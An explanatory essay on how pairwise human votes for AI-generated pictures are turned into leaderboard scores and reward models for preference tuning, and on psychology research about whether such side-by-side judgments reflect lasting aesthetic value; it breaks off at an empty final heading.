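# What pairwise aesthetic judgments measure and what tuning image generators on them optimizes

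## From a choice between two pictures to a tuned image generator

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its developers first train a base model on a large stock of captioned pictures. Many then train it further on evidence of what people like, which is called preference tuning. That evidence is mainly pairwise votes, in which one person looks at two pictures for the same prompt and picks the better one or the one they like more. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most of the downloadable generators on Arena, the largest public voting site for such pictures, have had some preference tuning.

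Votes also affect image generators' reputations. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) opens with the new generator's rank on that site and its 79-point gain over its predecessor.

A vote records one choice at one moment. People can like a picture at first sight because it is easy to take in (fluency), because they have seen something like it before, or because it excites them (arousal), and this kind of liking may fade. Whether votes track lasting value or passing reactions depends first on what the voter did and on how the vote is then processed and used to tune the generator.

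### One vote, from the screen to the generator

Suppose a visitor to Arena wants a picture of a country road in an Impressionist style. The site sends the prompt to two generators and shows their pictures side by side without naming the generators, and the visitor votes for one picture or declares a tie. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, calls votes of this kind "the closest proxy to real-world user satisfaction". The visitor gives no reason for the vote and cannot record whether the choice was close.

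To turn many votes into a ranking, Arena and similar sites use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every competitor gets a number *s*, its Bradley–Terry score, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one competitor beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance. Solved for the gap, the formula becomes

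$$s_A-s_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins 60% of its contests with B, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Only gaps matter, since adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. Gaps also add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must lead C by 0.81 and beat it 69% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. Real votes may or may not obey that rule.

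Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had given the opposite result. If the model currently gives A a 60% chance of winning, a win for A widens the gap between the scores by 0.4 of a step, and a win for B narrows it by 0.6. These changes cancel out when A wins 60% of the votes, so the scores settle at that point. The scores therefore measure how often people chose A, but not how much more they liked it.

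Leaderboards report the same quantity in Elo points, a scale from chess. One unit of Bradley–Terry score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a contest between models that write three-dimensional scenes as code, uses this conversion and sets the average competitor at 1,000. The 60% win rate is therefore a gap of about 70 points. *RSI Arena* (2026) calculates for its own ranking that a gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. A win rate of 75% requires 191 points, and Microsoft's 79 points correspond to 61%. On the art leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 29 November, with 953,510 votes and 88 generators, the leader scored 1,422 and the runner-up 1,418, so the leader should win 50.6% of their contests. It should win 72% against the generator in fifteenth place, which scored 1,258.

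Turning votes into scores loses some information. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people compare computer-built games, and *RSI Arena* both count a tie or a verdict of "both bad" as half a win for each side. A voter who dislikes both options therefore has the same effect on the scores as one who likes both equally. Such verdicts can be common. In the chatbot votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 17.0% were "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. Those votes concern text, and the shares for pictures may differ. But a Bradley–Terry score is relative in either case, so a picture can score highest in a set where nobody likes any of the pictures.

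Tuning needs scores for pictures that nobody has voted on yet. A preference model, also called a reward model, supplies them. It is a network that takes in a prompt and a picture and puts out one number. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained theirs to make the following quantity small, where *T* is the prompt, *f* the network's output and σ the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula:

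$$-\log\sigma\big(f(T,x_{\text{chosen}})-f(T,x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the network's output in place of a score fitted to each competitor. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) used an equivalent formula for PickScore, the preference model in *Pick-a-Pic*. They started from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and trained it on half a million votes in less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

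In the last stage, the generator makes pictures, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the generator towards whatever scored well. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked for the company behind Arena, describe the whole process in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They removed careless voters and poor prompts, which left about 5 million votes, cast from April 2025 to June 2026, on pictures from more than 100 generators. They trained a preference model on these votes and used it to tune FLUX.2-dev, a downloadable generator. At every training step, FLUX.2-dev made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, and training shifted it towards the pictures that scored well compared with others for the same prompt and away from those that scored badly.

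In blind voting on Arena, the tuned version scored 1,202 points and the base model 1,133. The 69-point gap implies a win rate of about 60%, as in the worked case above. That rate is calculated from the formula, since each version earned its score against the whole field and not in a direct match with the other. The gain also doesn't measure the effect of votes alone. Ban and colleagues added automatic checks on whether a picture contained what the prompt requested, because tuning on the preference score alone soon stopped improving the pictures.

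Votes can also influence a generator in other ways. Direct preference optimization skips the preference model and trains the generator directly on the chosen and rejected pictures. *FestDPO* (2026), a study of that method, still uses a set of 851,293 Pick-a-Pic pairs first released in 2023. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), developers also use preference models to filter training pictures, pick the best of several outputs, and grade new generators. The same vote from 2023 may have been used in all of these ways.

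### What the voters read before they chose

Most published preference models are trained on a few datasets. These include Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB, which Xu and colleagues used to train their model. Wu, Hao and colleagues assembled another, HPD v2, for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), and *HPSv3* (2025) describes its successor, HPD v3.

| Collection | Who judges | Form of the judgment | Size |
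|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Web users who wrote the prompt | One of two pictures, or a tie | 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users by the time of the paper |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Ranking of four pictures; nine or ten in the test set | 798,090 pairs |
| HPD v3 | Annotators who passed an entrance test, plus Midjourney users | One of two pictures | 1.17 million pairs kept for training |
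| ImageRewardDB | Annotators from a data company | Ratings, then a ranking of four to nine pictures | 136,892 pairs |
| Arena | Anyone who visits the site | One of two pictures, or a tie | About 5 million votes in the set that Ban and colleagues used |

Many of these "votes" were derived from rankings of several pictures rather than from direct choices between two. A ranking of four pictures contains six pairs, so the 107,515 rankings in HPD v2's training set yield its 645,090 comparisons.

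Pick-a-Pic's users judged results for their own prompts, so they knew what they had hoped to see. The instruction, as Mannering and colleagues quote it, was "Click the image you personally prefer." After each choice, a new picture replaced the losing one and the user chose again, until the user changed the prompt. The user had therefore already seen the previous winner but not the new picture, which gave the winner an advantage if people tend to like what is familiar. Other people found the choices hard to guess. Friends and co-workers of Kirstain and colleagues scored 68.0% when they tried, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. They could see the prompt and both pictures, but they did not know what the user had in mind.

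Wu and colleagues gave HPD v2's contractors a page of rules. It told them to rank pictures "from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which are two standards, and to weigh picture quality against the match with the prompt. If these conflicted, quality came first, and the prompt decided only between pictures of similar appeal. In one example, the prompt is for a cat with two horns on its head. A picture with elf ears instead of horns ranks higher because the other picture is blurred and malformed. A Pick-a-Pic user who cared more about the horns than about quality could have chosen the other picture without breaking any rule.

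For HPD v3, annotators weighed aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence. To qualify, they had to match the reference answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs, drawn from 600 that professional artists had judged. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and only pairs on which their agreement gave more than 95% confidence were used for training. This filter removes careless work, but it also removes pairs on which careful annotators disagree, so the preference model is never trained on those disagreements.

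ImageRewardDB has the longest instructions, and personal liking plays the smallest part in them. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate each picture from 1 to 7 for its match with the prompt, for fidelity and overall, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted those ratings. Fidelity means that things have their proper form, so Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn should have one horn. In most cases, fidelity and harmlessness count for more than the match with the prompt. Beauty is part of fidelity, since the top fidelity grade requires a picture to be "beautiful and coordinated". The definition of harm is broad and covers pictures that cause psychological discomfort, so a horror scene can rank lower because it disturbs viewers as its maker intended.

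Visitors to Arena write prompts for their own purposes. In an analysis of more than 4 million prompts, Arena classed about 43% as photorealistic or cinematic and about 10% as 3D work. The rest included logos, posters, portraits and lettering. About 15% of prompts were too muddled to support a comparison, and the site now filters them out. A model's rank can vary with the purpose. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked thirteenth overall and sixth for portraits. The overall score gives equal weight to a vote against a misspelt logo and a vote for a dreamy landscape. Since 26 October 2026, the image ranking has also counted votes from sessions in which an AI agent works through a task, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

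"Preference" therefore refers to several quantities, and there is some evidence that the difference matters. If all the collections measured the same thing, a preference model trained on one should do about as well on another. But PickScore and ImageReward each did better on the test set from their own collection. On Pick-a-Pic's test votes, Kirstain and colleagues found PickScore right 70.5% of the time and ImageReward 61.1%. On ImageReward's test set, Wu and colleagues found ImageReward right 65.1% of the time and PickScore 62.9%. We can't tell from these figures how much the wording of the instructions matters, because the collections also differ in their prompts, pictures and voters.

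Mannering and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a small study. Their 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and some by "aesthetic preference", and then rated how attractive each face was. Attractive faces ranked higher under both instructions, and this tendency was stronger under the aesthetic one (p = 0.028, one-sided test). The study supports the claim that wording can change the result, but with so few people and only faces, it doesn't show how large the effect would be for landscapes or logos.

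### Three senses in which value can last

Durable value is value that shows in later judgments, after repeated viewing, or under informed scrutiny, and a picture can fail each of these tests.

The least demanding test of an aesthetic judgment is whether the same person makes it again later. A researcher shows someone the same pair after some weeks and counts how often the choice repeats. If people gave ratings, the researcher computes the test–retest correlation, which measures how closely the second set of ratings matches the first. A repeated choice is little evidence of merit, since a person may keep picking the same gaudy sunset. But a choice that the person would reverse a month later is a poor guide to anything lasting. The procedures for Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and ImageRewardDB collect each judgment on one occasion, and HPD v2 does not record which contractor made which choice.

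Liking may also have to last through repeated viewing. People can come to like a thing more merely because they have seen it before (the mere exposure effect), or less because they have seen it, or things like it, too often (satiation). For votes, which picture people like more matters more than how much they like either one. If people tire of both pictures at the same rate, the winner is still the better one to live with, but if they tire of the winner faster, they can end up preferring the loser. This test suits image generators especially well because many people see their pictures every day.

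David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the classic source for a third demand, that admiration survive informed scrutiny and time. Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the viewer, not a property of the object, but he still wanted to explain why some judgments of taste are better than others. He took the standard to be the joint verdict of good critics, who notice fine details, have practice in the art, have compared many works, are free of prejudice and have good sense. Fashion or authority can keep a bad poet popular for some years, but that admiration fades with time. Homer pleased people in ancient Athens and still pleased them in the London of Hume's day, long after every ancient fashion had died out.

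Hume also described the problem that a sceptic sees in quick votes. He wrote that some beauty is "florid and superficial, pleases at first", but "soon palls upon the taste", and that "a flutter or hurry of thought" confuses the real sentiment at a first reading. He counted comparison among a critic's qualifications, but he meant long acquaintance with many kinds of excellence, and seeing two pictures on a screen provides very little of that.

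A work's survival may produce the admiration that the test of time takes it to prove. The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith argued in *Contingencies of Value* (1988) that a lasting work shapes the taste by which later readers judge it. Schools teach Homer because his work has lasted, and some of their pupils later run schools themselves and keep teaching him. A defender of Hume can answer that Athens and London had different prejudices, which are very unlikely to have all favoured the same poet by accident. That answer requires the verdicts to be independent, and they were not entirely independent, since London read Homer partly because Rome had. Long survival is better evidence when a work won its admirers without the help of an inherited reputation.

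Generated pictures are too new for Hume's full test. But researchers can have trained viewers study the pictures at length, return to them later, and rank them, then check whether that ranking matches the voters'. The artists who judged the 600 pairs for *HPSv3* were trained and agreed with each other 80% of the time, but that figure doesn't reflect a second viewing.

The three demands can conflict. Critics have admired Goya's painting of Saturn devouring his son for well over a century, but few people would want it in their dining room. A calm photograph of a lake might hang there for years without interesting any critic.

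### What a vote might be tracking

The most favourable answer is that votes track quality. Voters see real faults and merits, and would see the same ones a month later or after some training. In 2023, Xu and colleagues' annotators marked distorted or missing body parts in about 21% of pictures, and faults like these look no better on repeated viewing. If this answer is right, votes should predict later judgments and those of informed viewers.

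Alternatively, votes may reflect passing reactions. If so, processing fluency, familiarity and arousal should predict which picture wins, and the winner's advantage should shrink when the same people see the pictures again later or live with them for a while.

Votes may also track an average that fits few people. A 60% win rate can arise because everyone leans slightly towards A, or because six people in ten firmly want A and the other four firmly want B. The Bradley–Terry score is 0.41 in both cases. In the second case, it would describe hardly anyone, even if each voter's taste were durable. Pick-a-Pic data can be used to check for this because it includes an anonymous identifier for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to model the tastes of the 631 users with the most votes separately.

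These answers can be true at the same time, in proportions that depend on which generators are being compared. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the small public version of GLIDE, a much weaker system, but 65.2% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. A plain difference in quality can settle a contest between unequal generators, while a contest between similar ones leaves far more room for passing reactions and private taste. The two best generators for art are now four points apart, so contests at the top are between similar generators.

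## How judging side by side differs from looking at one picture

When two generated pictures are almost equally good, the voter decides by small differences, which are visible because both pictures are on screen. Someone who later sees the winner on a poster or beside a news article usually sees it alone. Psychologists call the voter's situation joint evaluation and the later viewer's separate evaluation. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) treats the two as ends of a continuum, since a person who views one house today may remember another from last week, and reviews experiments in which preferences reverse between the two situations.

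### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

In one of these experiments, participants imagined that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer for a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 compared with $31,200. Participants who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

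Hsee's explanation is the evaluability hypothesis. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent average, but few know whether 70 programs is a lot. When they see one candidate alone, they base the offer almost entirely on grades. Next to a rival with 10 programs, 70 looks impressive, so experience gains weight. Grades gain much less because they were already easy to judge. If the shift is large enough, the more experienced candidate gets the higher offer.

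How hard an attribute is to judge depends on what the judge knows. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two applicants who scored 610 and 590 on the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools. When judges see only one applicant, those who know only that higher is better will rate the two about equally. Those who know that the average is 600 will consider 610 good and 590 bad, while those who know that it is 500 will consider both good and rate them about equally. Judges who see both applicants together will rate the one with 610 higher in all three cases.

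Extending the hypothesis to pictures is a natural step, but it is an inference. Viewers know how many fingers a hand should have, so a sixth finger looks wrong with or without a second picture for comparison. They have no such reference point for skin texture or vivid colour, so they may notice that a picture has slightly more of either only when a plainer one is beside it.

### Choices that people enjoy less

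A reversal between two groups of judges doesn't show which group is right. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued that the comparing group can be wrong about its own future feelings. People choose by comparing options but then experience their choice mostly without the alternative beside it, so they overestimate how much a difference of degree will matter to them. Hsee and Zhang called this error distinction bias and expected it to be absent when one option is good and the other bad, since people can tell good from bad without comparing.

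Their first experiment asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. One group considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered a single figure.

| Copies sold | Mean happiness, all four figures seen | Mean happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
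| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Between 80 and 240 copies, happiness rises by 5.2 points in the group that compared sales figures and by 0.7 in the groups that saw only one figure. Between no sales and 80 copies, happiness rises a lot in the groups that saw one figure, and the comparing group even underestimated this rise. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, which students can easily judge without a comparison, both kinds of group gave almost the same answers.

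In the second experiment, with 360 students, those who compared the tasks expected to be happier after reading 25 pleasant words than after reading 10 (6.73 versus 6.03). Students who actually read one of the lists reported happiness of 6.27 after 25 words and 6.69 after 10, which is not a significant difference. The results for unpleasant words were similar.

A third experiment, with 243 students in China, is the closest to voting and then living with the winner. One option was to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some students chose for themselves and others chose for fellow students, and 65% of each group picked the failure with the larger chocolate. But students who received one option without knowing about the other averaged −0.71 with the failure and 2.41 with the success, on a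 scale from −4 to +4.

Another reason a majority can choose the option that feels worse on average is that most people may slightly prefer it while a few strongly prefer the other. Hsee and Zhang thought this unlikely here, because the choosers had also mispredicted the effect of the chocolate itself. Those choosing for others expected the larger piece to give 2.2 points more pleasure than the smaller one, but it gave no more. When picture votes differ from average feelings, either misprediction or uneven strength of preference could be the reason.

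Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments with 824 online participants in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The book-sales result replicated, but the word-list result did not, because people who compared the tasks did not consistently overpredict the difference. The word-list task differed somewhat from the original in that participants copied and pasted the words. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

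The result that held up compares imagined feelings with other imagined feelings, since nobody in the book experiment sold a book. It supports the claim that comparing options makes people expect larger differences between them. The further claim, that people then choose things they enjoy less, still rests on the original chocolate experiment and a similar one by the same researchers.

### Whether comparison distorts liking or detects it

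Some researchers instead trust comparisons more than single ratings. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) had 250 people rate art by humans and by AI on a numbered scale. In a separate experiment, 102 people had to choose one of two works. The forced choice showed a preference for human art that the ratings did not reliably show. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that rating scales may be too insensitive to detect a real preference.

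That conflict fits either reading, because judging side by side could find a preference where a scale finds none either by being more sensitive or by exaggerating small differences.

*Measuring Aesthetic Preferences of Neural Style Transfer* (2022) provides direct evidence that forced choice can be more sensitive than rating. The study tested 75 portraits that software had repainted in the style of another image, with three of the software's settings varied in small steps. Choices by 55 participants showed clear differences in appeal for all three settings, while ratings showed a significant difference for only one. However, the design favoured forced choice. Each setting received 2,750 choices but only 275 ratings, and participants rated only their favourite picture from each set of five, which removed most of the contrast that a scale could have recorded.

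Comparing pictures side by side is not always more reliable than judging them one at a time. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people judge pictures from four generators side by side and in three ways that treated each picture alone. They measured agreement between judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement exceeded 0.5 in all but one of the single-picture tests, but was below 0.5 in 6 of the 12 side-by-side tests. The judges were assessing how well a picture matched its prompt, so the result may not hold for judgments of how much they like it.

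The most telling evidence of distortion comes from labels. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) showed 119 people 28 images, randomly labelling half as made by humans and half as made by AI. People rated the images labelled as AI lower on all eight qualities, including how bright and colourful they were. Because the labels were random, they must have caused even the difference in colourfulness. In a second experiment, 415 people each saw only one kind of label. The gaps in price and skill remained, but the gap in colourfulness was no longer significant. Horton and colleagues think that seeing both labels back to back had enlarged the bias. The second design was also less able to detect small effects, which could explain part of the change.

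Earlier comparisons can influence a choice even without labels. In *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018) asked 704 students across their experiments to choose the more beautiful of two abstract paintings. They then paired the chosen painting with more beautiful ones and the rejected painting with uglier ones, before showing the original pair again. Students reversed their first choice more often than after a series without those two paintings, but only when they had picked the more beautiful paintings in between. The original pairs had been selected to split opinion almost evenly, so there was little initial preference to overcome.

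Bradley–Terry scores do not account for such carry-over. In Pick-a-Pic, the winning picture was kept and compared with a new one, so a win over an ugly picture could have made it look better in the next comparison. Ratings of single pictures have a similar weakness. In *Beauty in abstract paintings*, participants rated the same images as more beautiful after seeing the least beautiful ones than after the most beautiful ones.

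Forced-choice experiments also produce conflicting results. In *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (van Hees and Varlet, 2023), people who chose between a human work and one by the generator DALL·E 2 tended to prefer the AI work, the reverse of what Jacobs and colleagues found. The results could differ because the experiments used different pictures, without any distortion in the judgments. Even a sensitive method therefore does not by itself establish a general preference, because the result depends on which pictures are compared. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) raises the same problem for rankings of generators.

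The two readings are compatible. A voter who judges that one picture has finer detail is usually right, but may give that difference too much weight when choosing between the pictures.

### Eleven seconds in front of two pictures

Whether the theory applies to picture votes depends partly on whether voters compare the pictures or form a separate impression of each and report the stronger one. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people during 1,800 choices. Each person saw 60 prompts, each with two realistic AI pictures, and picked one with no time limit or stated criteria. They then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers had removed pairs with severe faults, so the comparisons resembled those between good generators.

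Participants took 11.0 seconds on average to make a choice, with a standard deviation of 6.6. They spent only about 4.4 of those seconds looking at the two pictures and presumably spent much of the rest reading the prompt. They evaluated the pictures jointly, returning to each about three times and switching directly between the two about once every three seconds.

Until the last second or so, people divided their gaze almost evenly between the pictures. Their gaze then shifted towards the one they were about to choose, and was on it about 80% of the time at the moment of choice. Where people looked first did not predict their choice. A statistical model that used all the gaze measurements predicted the choice correctly in 75.1% of trials, but where people looked last predicted it just as well on its own, at 76%. Without that final glance, the model was correct in 67.6% of trials, compared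 with 50% for guessing.

These figures don't show that looking at a picture longer made people like it more. People may look longer at what they already prefer, although Papadopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work in which gaze also influenced preference. The figures don't show which details people were comparing either, since the analysis treated each picture as a whole.

Participants reported low confidence in about one choice in six, and in those trials they switched between the pictures more often per second. In a standard set of votes, these choices count as much as confident ones. The researchers paid the participants, who were young volunteers, and asked them to evaluate each pair carefully. Visitors to a voting site may decide faster and with less care.

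### From the experiments to picture votes

Most generated pictures are chosen side by side and then viewed alone, but some are compared at both stages. A designer who needs a logo that stands out among competitors' logos should compare them, because customers will. Hsee and Zhang give the similar example of a dress for a party, and they advise choosing something the same way one will later experience it. They also accept comparison when the aim is something other than enjoyment, such as finding the most able student. An engineer who wants to know which generator draws better hands can reasonably put the hands side by side.

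If distinction bias does apply to pictures, it makes the less enjoyable picture win a vote only when there is a trade-off. Suppose one picture is slightly sharper and the other has a mood that suits the subject. People may vote for the sharper picture but not notice its extra sharpness when they later see it alone. If two pictures differ only in sharpness and everyone prefers the sharper one, comparison may exaggerate the benefit, but the sharper picture is still at least as good when seen alone.

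Scores based on side-by-side votes can exaggerate small differences. If a difference is tiny but obvious side by side, 90% of voters may choose the same picture. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that share into a gap of 382 Elo points, even though people who saw the two pictures on different days might like them equally.

No experiment on distinction bias had people vote between generated pictures and then live with one, and the one that used pictures gives a reason to be cautious about applying the bias to such votes. Hsee and Zhang paired a 72-decibel noise with a picture of an ugly adult, and a 78-decibel noise with a picture of a cute baby. People who compared the pairs preferred the one with the quieter noise, but people who experienced only one pair were happier with the baby. Comparing the pairs made the noise seem more important than it was, while people who saw only one picture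 could easily tell how appealing it was. Votes between an attractive picture and an ugly one should therefore predict later enjoyment fairly well. The risk of a misleading vote is greater when both pictures are attractive and differ only in degree, as at the top of a leaderboard.

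## Liking what is easy to take in

One of two attractive pictures may be easier to take in because its subject stands out better from the background or its scene looks more like other scenes of the kind. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that people get more aesthetic pleasure from things they process more easily, or more fluently. If they are right, a vote for a picture may partly reflect how easily the voter took it in during the first few seconds.

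### How ease turns into liking

According to the theory, some feature of a picture, or something the viewer has seen before, makes the picture easier to perceive or understand. This ease feels mildly good. The viewer is looking at the picture and knows of no other cause for the feeling, so they credit it to the picture and find the picture beautiful. Reber and colleagues define beauty as a pleasure that people feel towards an object without reasoning about it. They distinguish it from aesthetic value, which people often judge by reasoning and which an unpleasant picture can have.

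Several features that artists and philosophers have long linked with beauty also make things easier to process. People recognise a shape faster when it is sharp or contrasts strongly with its background. A symmetrical pattern contains less information than an asymmetrical one, because one half repeats the other. People also recognise typical members of a category more easily than unusual ones, and they prefer typical faces, dogs, birds and watches.

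Two experiments that Reber and colleagues review suggest that these features please people because they are easy to take in. The first used dot patterns that contained the same amount of information but were symmetrical around a vertical, horizontal or diagonal axis. People detect vertical symmetry fastest and diagonal symmetry slowest, and their ratings of how good the patterns looked followed the same order. In the second, participants studied random dot patterns that were all variations on a prototype they never saw. They later preferred the prototype to other new patterns and wrongly remembered having seen it. Because the prototype was an arbitrary arrangement of dots, this preference must have come from what they had just learned rather than from an inborn taste.

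People often prefer complex pictures, even though a single line is easier to process than a landscape. Reber and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that ease gives the most pleasure when it is unexpected. Viewers expect a line to be easy, but a crowded scene that turns out to be clear can delight them. This makes the theory harder to test, because ease can explain a liking for simple pictures and unexpected ease can explain a liking for complex ones. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of ease, such as recognition speed.

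### Making the same picture easier to see

The best evidence comes from experiments that vary how easy a picture is to take in without changing the picture itself. *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) reports three experiments with 109 people. In the first, an outline flashed up too briefly for participants to notice, followed by a slightly degraded drawing of an everyday object, such as a bird or a desk. Participants recognised the drawing faster and judged it prettier when the outline matched it. In the other two experiments, people gave better ratings to shapes with stronger contrast and to pictures shown for longer.

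To test whether people like contrast for its own sake, Reber and Schwarz later showed them circles of varying contrast for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Contrast affected people's judgments at short durations but not at 10 seconds, when even a faint circle is easy to see. If people simply liked contrast, it should have affected their judgments just as much at 10 seconds.

This result suggests that a longer look can remove some of the advantage of an easy picture. In the eye-tracking study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, people looked at each picture for only about 2.2 seconds on average, which is closer to the short exposures than to the long one. But circles are a poor guide to the exact timing for detailed pictures, which need more time to take in and give people much more to judge than contrast.

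Another experiment tested whether people rely on the good feeling or on the ease itself. Participants saw a word and then a picture. They liked the picture most when the word named it, somewhat less when the word was related to it, such as "key" before a picture of a lock, and least when the word was unrelated. The researchers then repeated the experiment with background music. Telling participants that the music might affect their feelings removed the preference for pictures after related words, but telling them that it might affect how easily things came to mind did not. People therefore seem to judge by the pleasant feeling, and to ignore it once they have another explanation for it.

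*Do I really feel it?* (Forster, Fabi and Leder, 2015) gives a better idea of how large these effects are. In its experiment, 55 people saw 120 line drawings covered with visual noise, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each. They wore electrodes that recorded nothing, and after most drawings they saw a fake curve that supposedly showed how easily they had processed the drawing. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their liking at 3.92 on average after an "easy" curve and 3.72 after a "hard" one. Real ease, which was varied through the duration, had about the same effect. Average liking rose from 3.74 at the shortest duration to 3.95 at the longest. Partial eta squared, the share of variance that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside, was 0.09 for the fake feedback and 0.10 for the duration.

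In a second experiment, with 56 people, a falling curve meant "easy". Duration again affected liking, but the gap between the two kinds of feedback shrank to 0.10 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.07). Forster and colleagues had also excluded everyone who disbelieved the feedback, 8 people in the first experiment and 40 in the second, so the feedback results come from the more trusting participants. The duration results are firmer, but the effect is only about a fifth of a point. An effect of that size would rarely overturn a clear preference, though it could decide a vote between two nearly equal pictures.

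### Pleasure at once, interest with effort

Fluency theory has trouble explaining art that people enjoy because it is difficult. Laura Graf and Jan Landwehr proposed the pleasure–interest model to explain it. In their model, people first process a picture automatically, and an easy picture gives them pleasure. They may stop there, but if they have a reason to go on, they examine the picture with effort. A hard picture that becomes easier during this stage interests them, while one that stays hard confuses them.

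Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, tested the model on 424 Americans with nine abstract digital pictures. They chose the pictures from 458 by one artist, using earlier ratings to select three that were easy to process, three that were moderately easy and three that were hard. Participants first rated how easy each picture felt to process. Some then judged the pictures by gut feeling, while others thought of a title for each picture before judging it. Within each group, some participants rated how pleasing the pictures were and others how interesting. Everyone then rated ease again, and any increase counted as a reduction in difficulty.

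Pleasure rose clearly with ease (partial eta squared of about 0.33). The effect was much larger than in the experiments with line drawings, although the pictures here also differed in many ways besides ease. The link was weaker among people who had invented titles. Ease had no significant effect on interest (partial eta squared of about 0.01). Graf and Landwehr explain this by two effects that cancel out: easy pictures have some direct appeal, while hard ones leave more difficulty to overcome. In support, they found that difficulty fell most for the hard pictures and for people who invented titles, and that a larger fall went with more interest.

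That support is weak because the indirect effect on interest was tiny. Its confidence interval ran from −0.034 to −0.003 in standardised units, compared with 0.191 to 0.304 for the path from ease to pleasure. Inventing titles also raised interest by about the same amount for easy and hard pictures, so effort did not help the hard ones in particular.

In Graf and Landwehr's second study, 502 people judged ordinary and unusual designs of chairs, lamps and bikes. They found typical chairs and lamps more pleasing and more attractive, and unusual ones more interesting. Attractiveness was more closely related to pleasure than to interest. If voting for the better picture is an overall judgment like attractiveness, pleasure should influence the vote more than interest does. However, people rated the unusual bikes higher on all three measures. Graf and Landwehr judged the bike pictures unsuitable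 and dropped them from the main analysis, so its results cover only chairs and lamps.

Effort may increase appreciation only when the viewer finds some meaning. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that separately varied the complexity of abstract artworks and how easily people could find meaning in them. People judged complex works more beautiful than simple ones, but only when they could easily find meaning in them.

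Husselman and colleagues then added a physiological measure, recording the brain's electrical activity in 16 people as they viewed 27 photographs of graffiti for eight seconds each. The photographs formed three groups, from simple and meaningless to complex and meaningful. Liking rose by about one standard deviation from the first group to the last. Because complexity and meaning rose together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis treated the 144 ratings per group as independent, although they came from only 16 people.

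The brain recordings add little. Husselman and colleagues expected alpha waves, a rhythm associated with relaxed attention, to be stronger for the pictures that people liked more. Alpha activity differed significantly between the groups at only three of 19 recording sites, and at one of these it was strongest for the simplest pictures. A second experiment separated a brief first look from a longer, reflective one. Alpha activity differed between the two stages at most sites, which is consistent with two kinds of processing but doesn't show that effort produced the liking.

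### Portraits that people came to like

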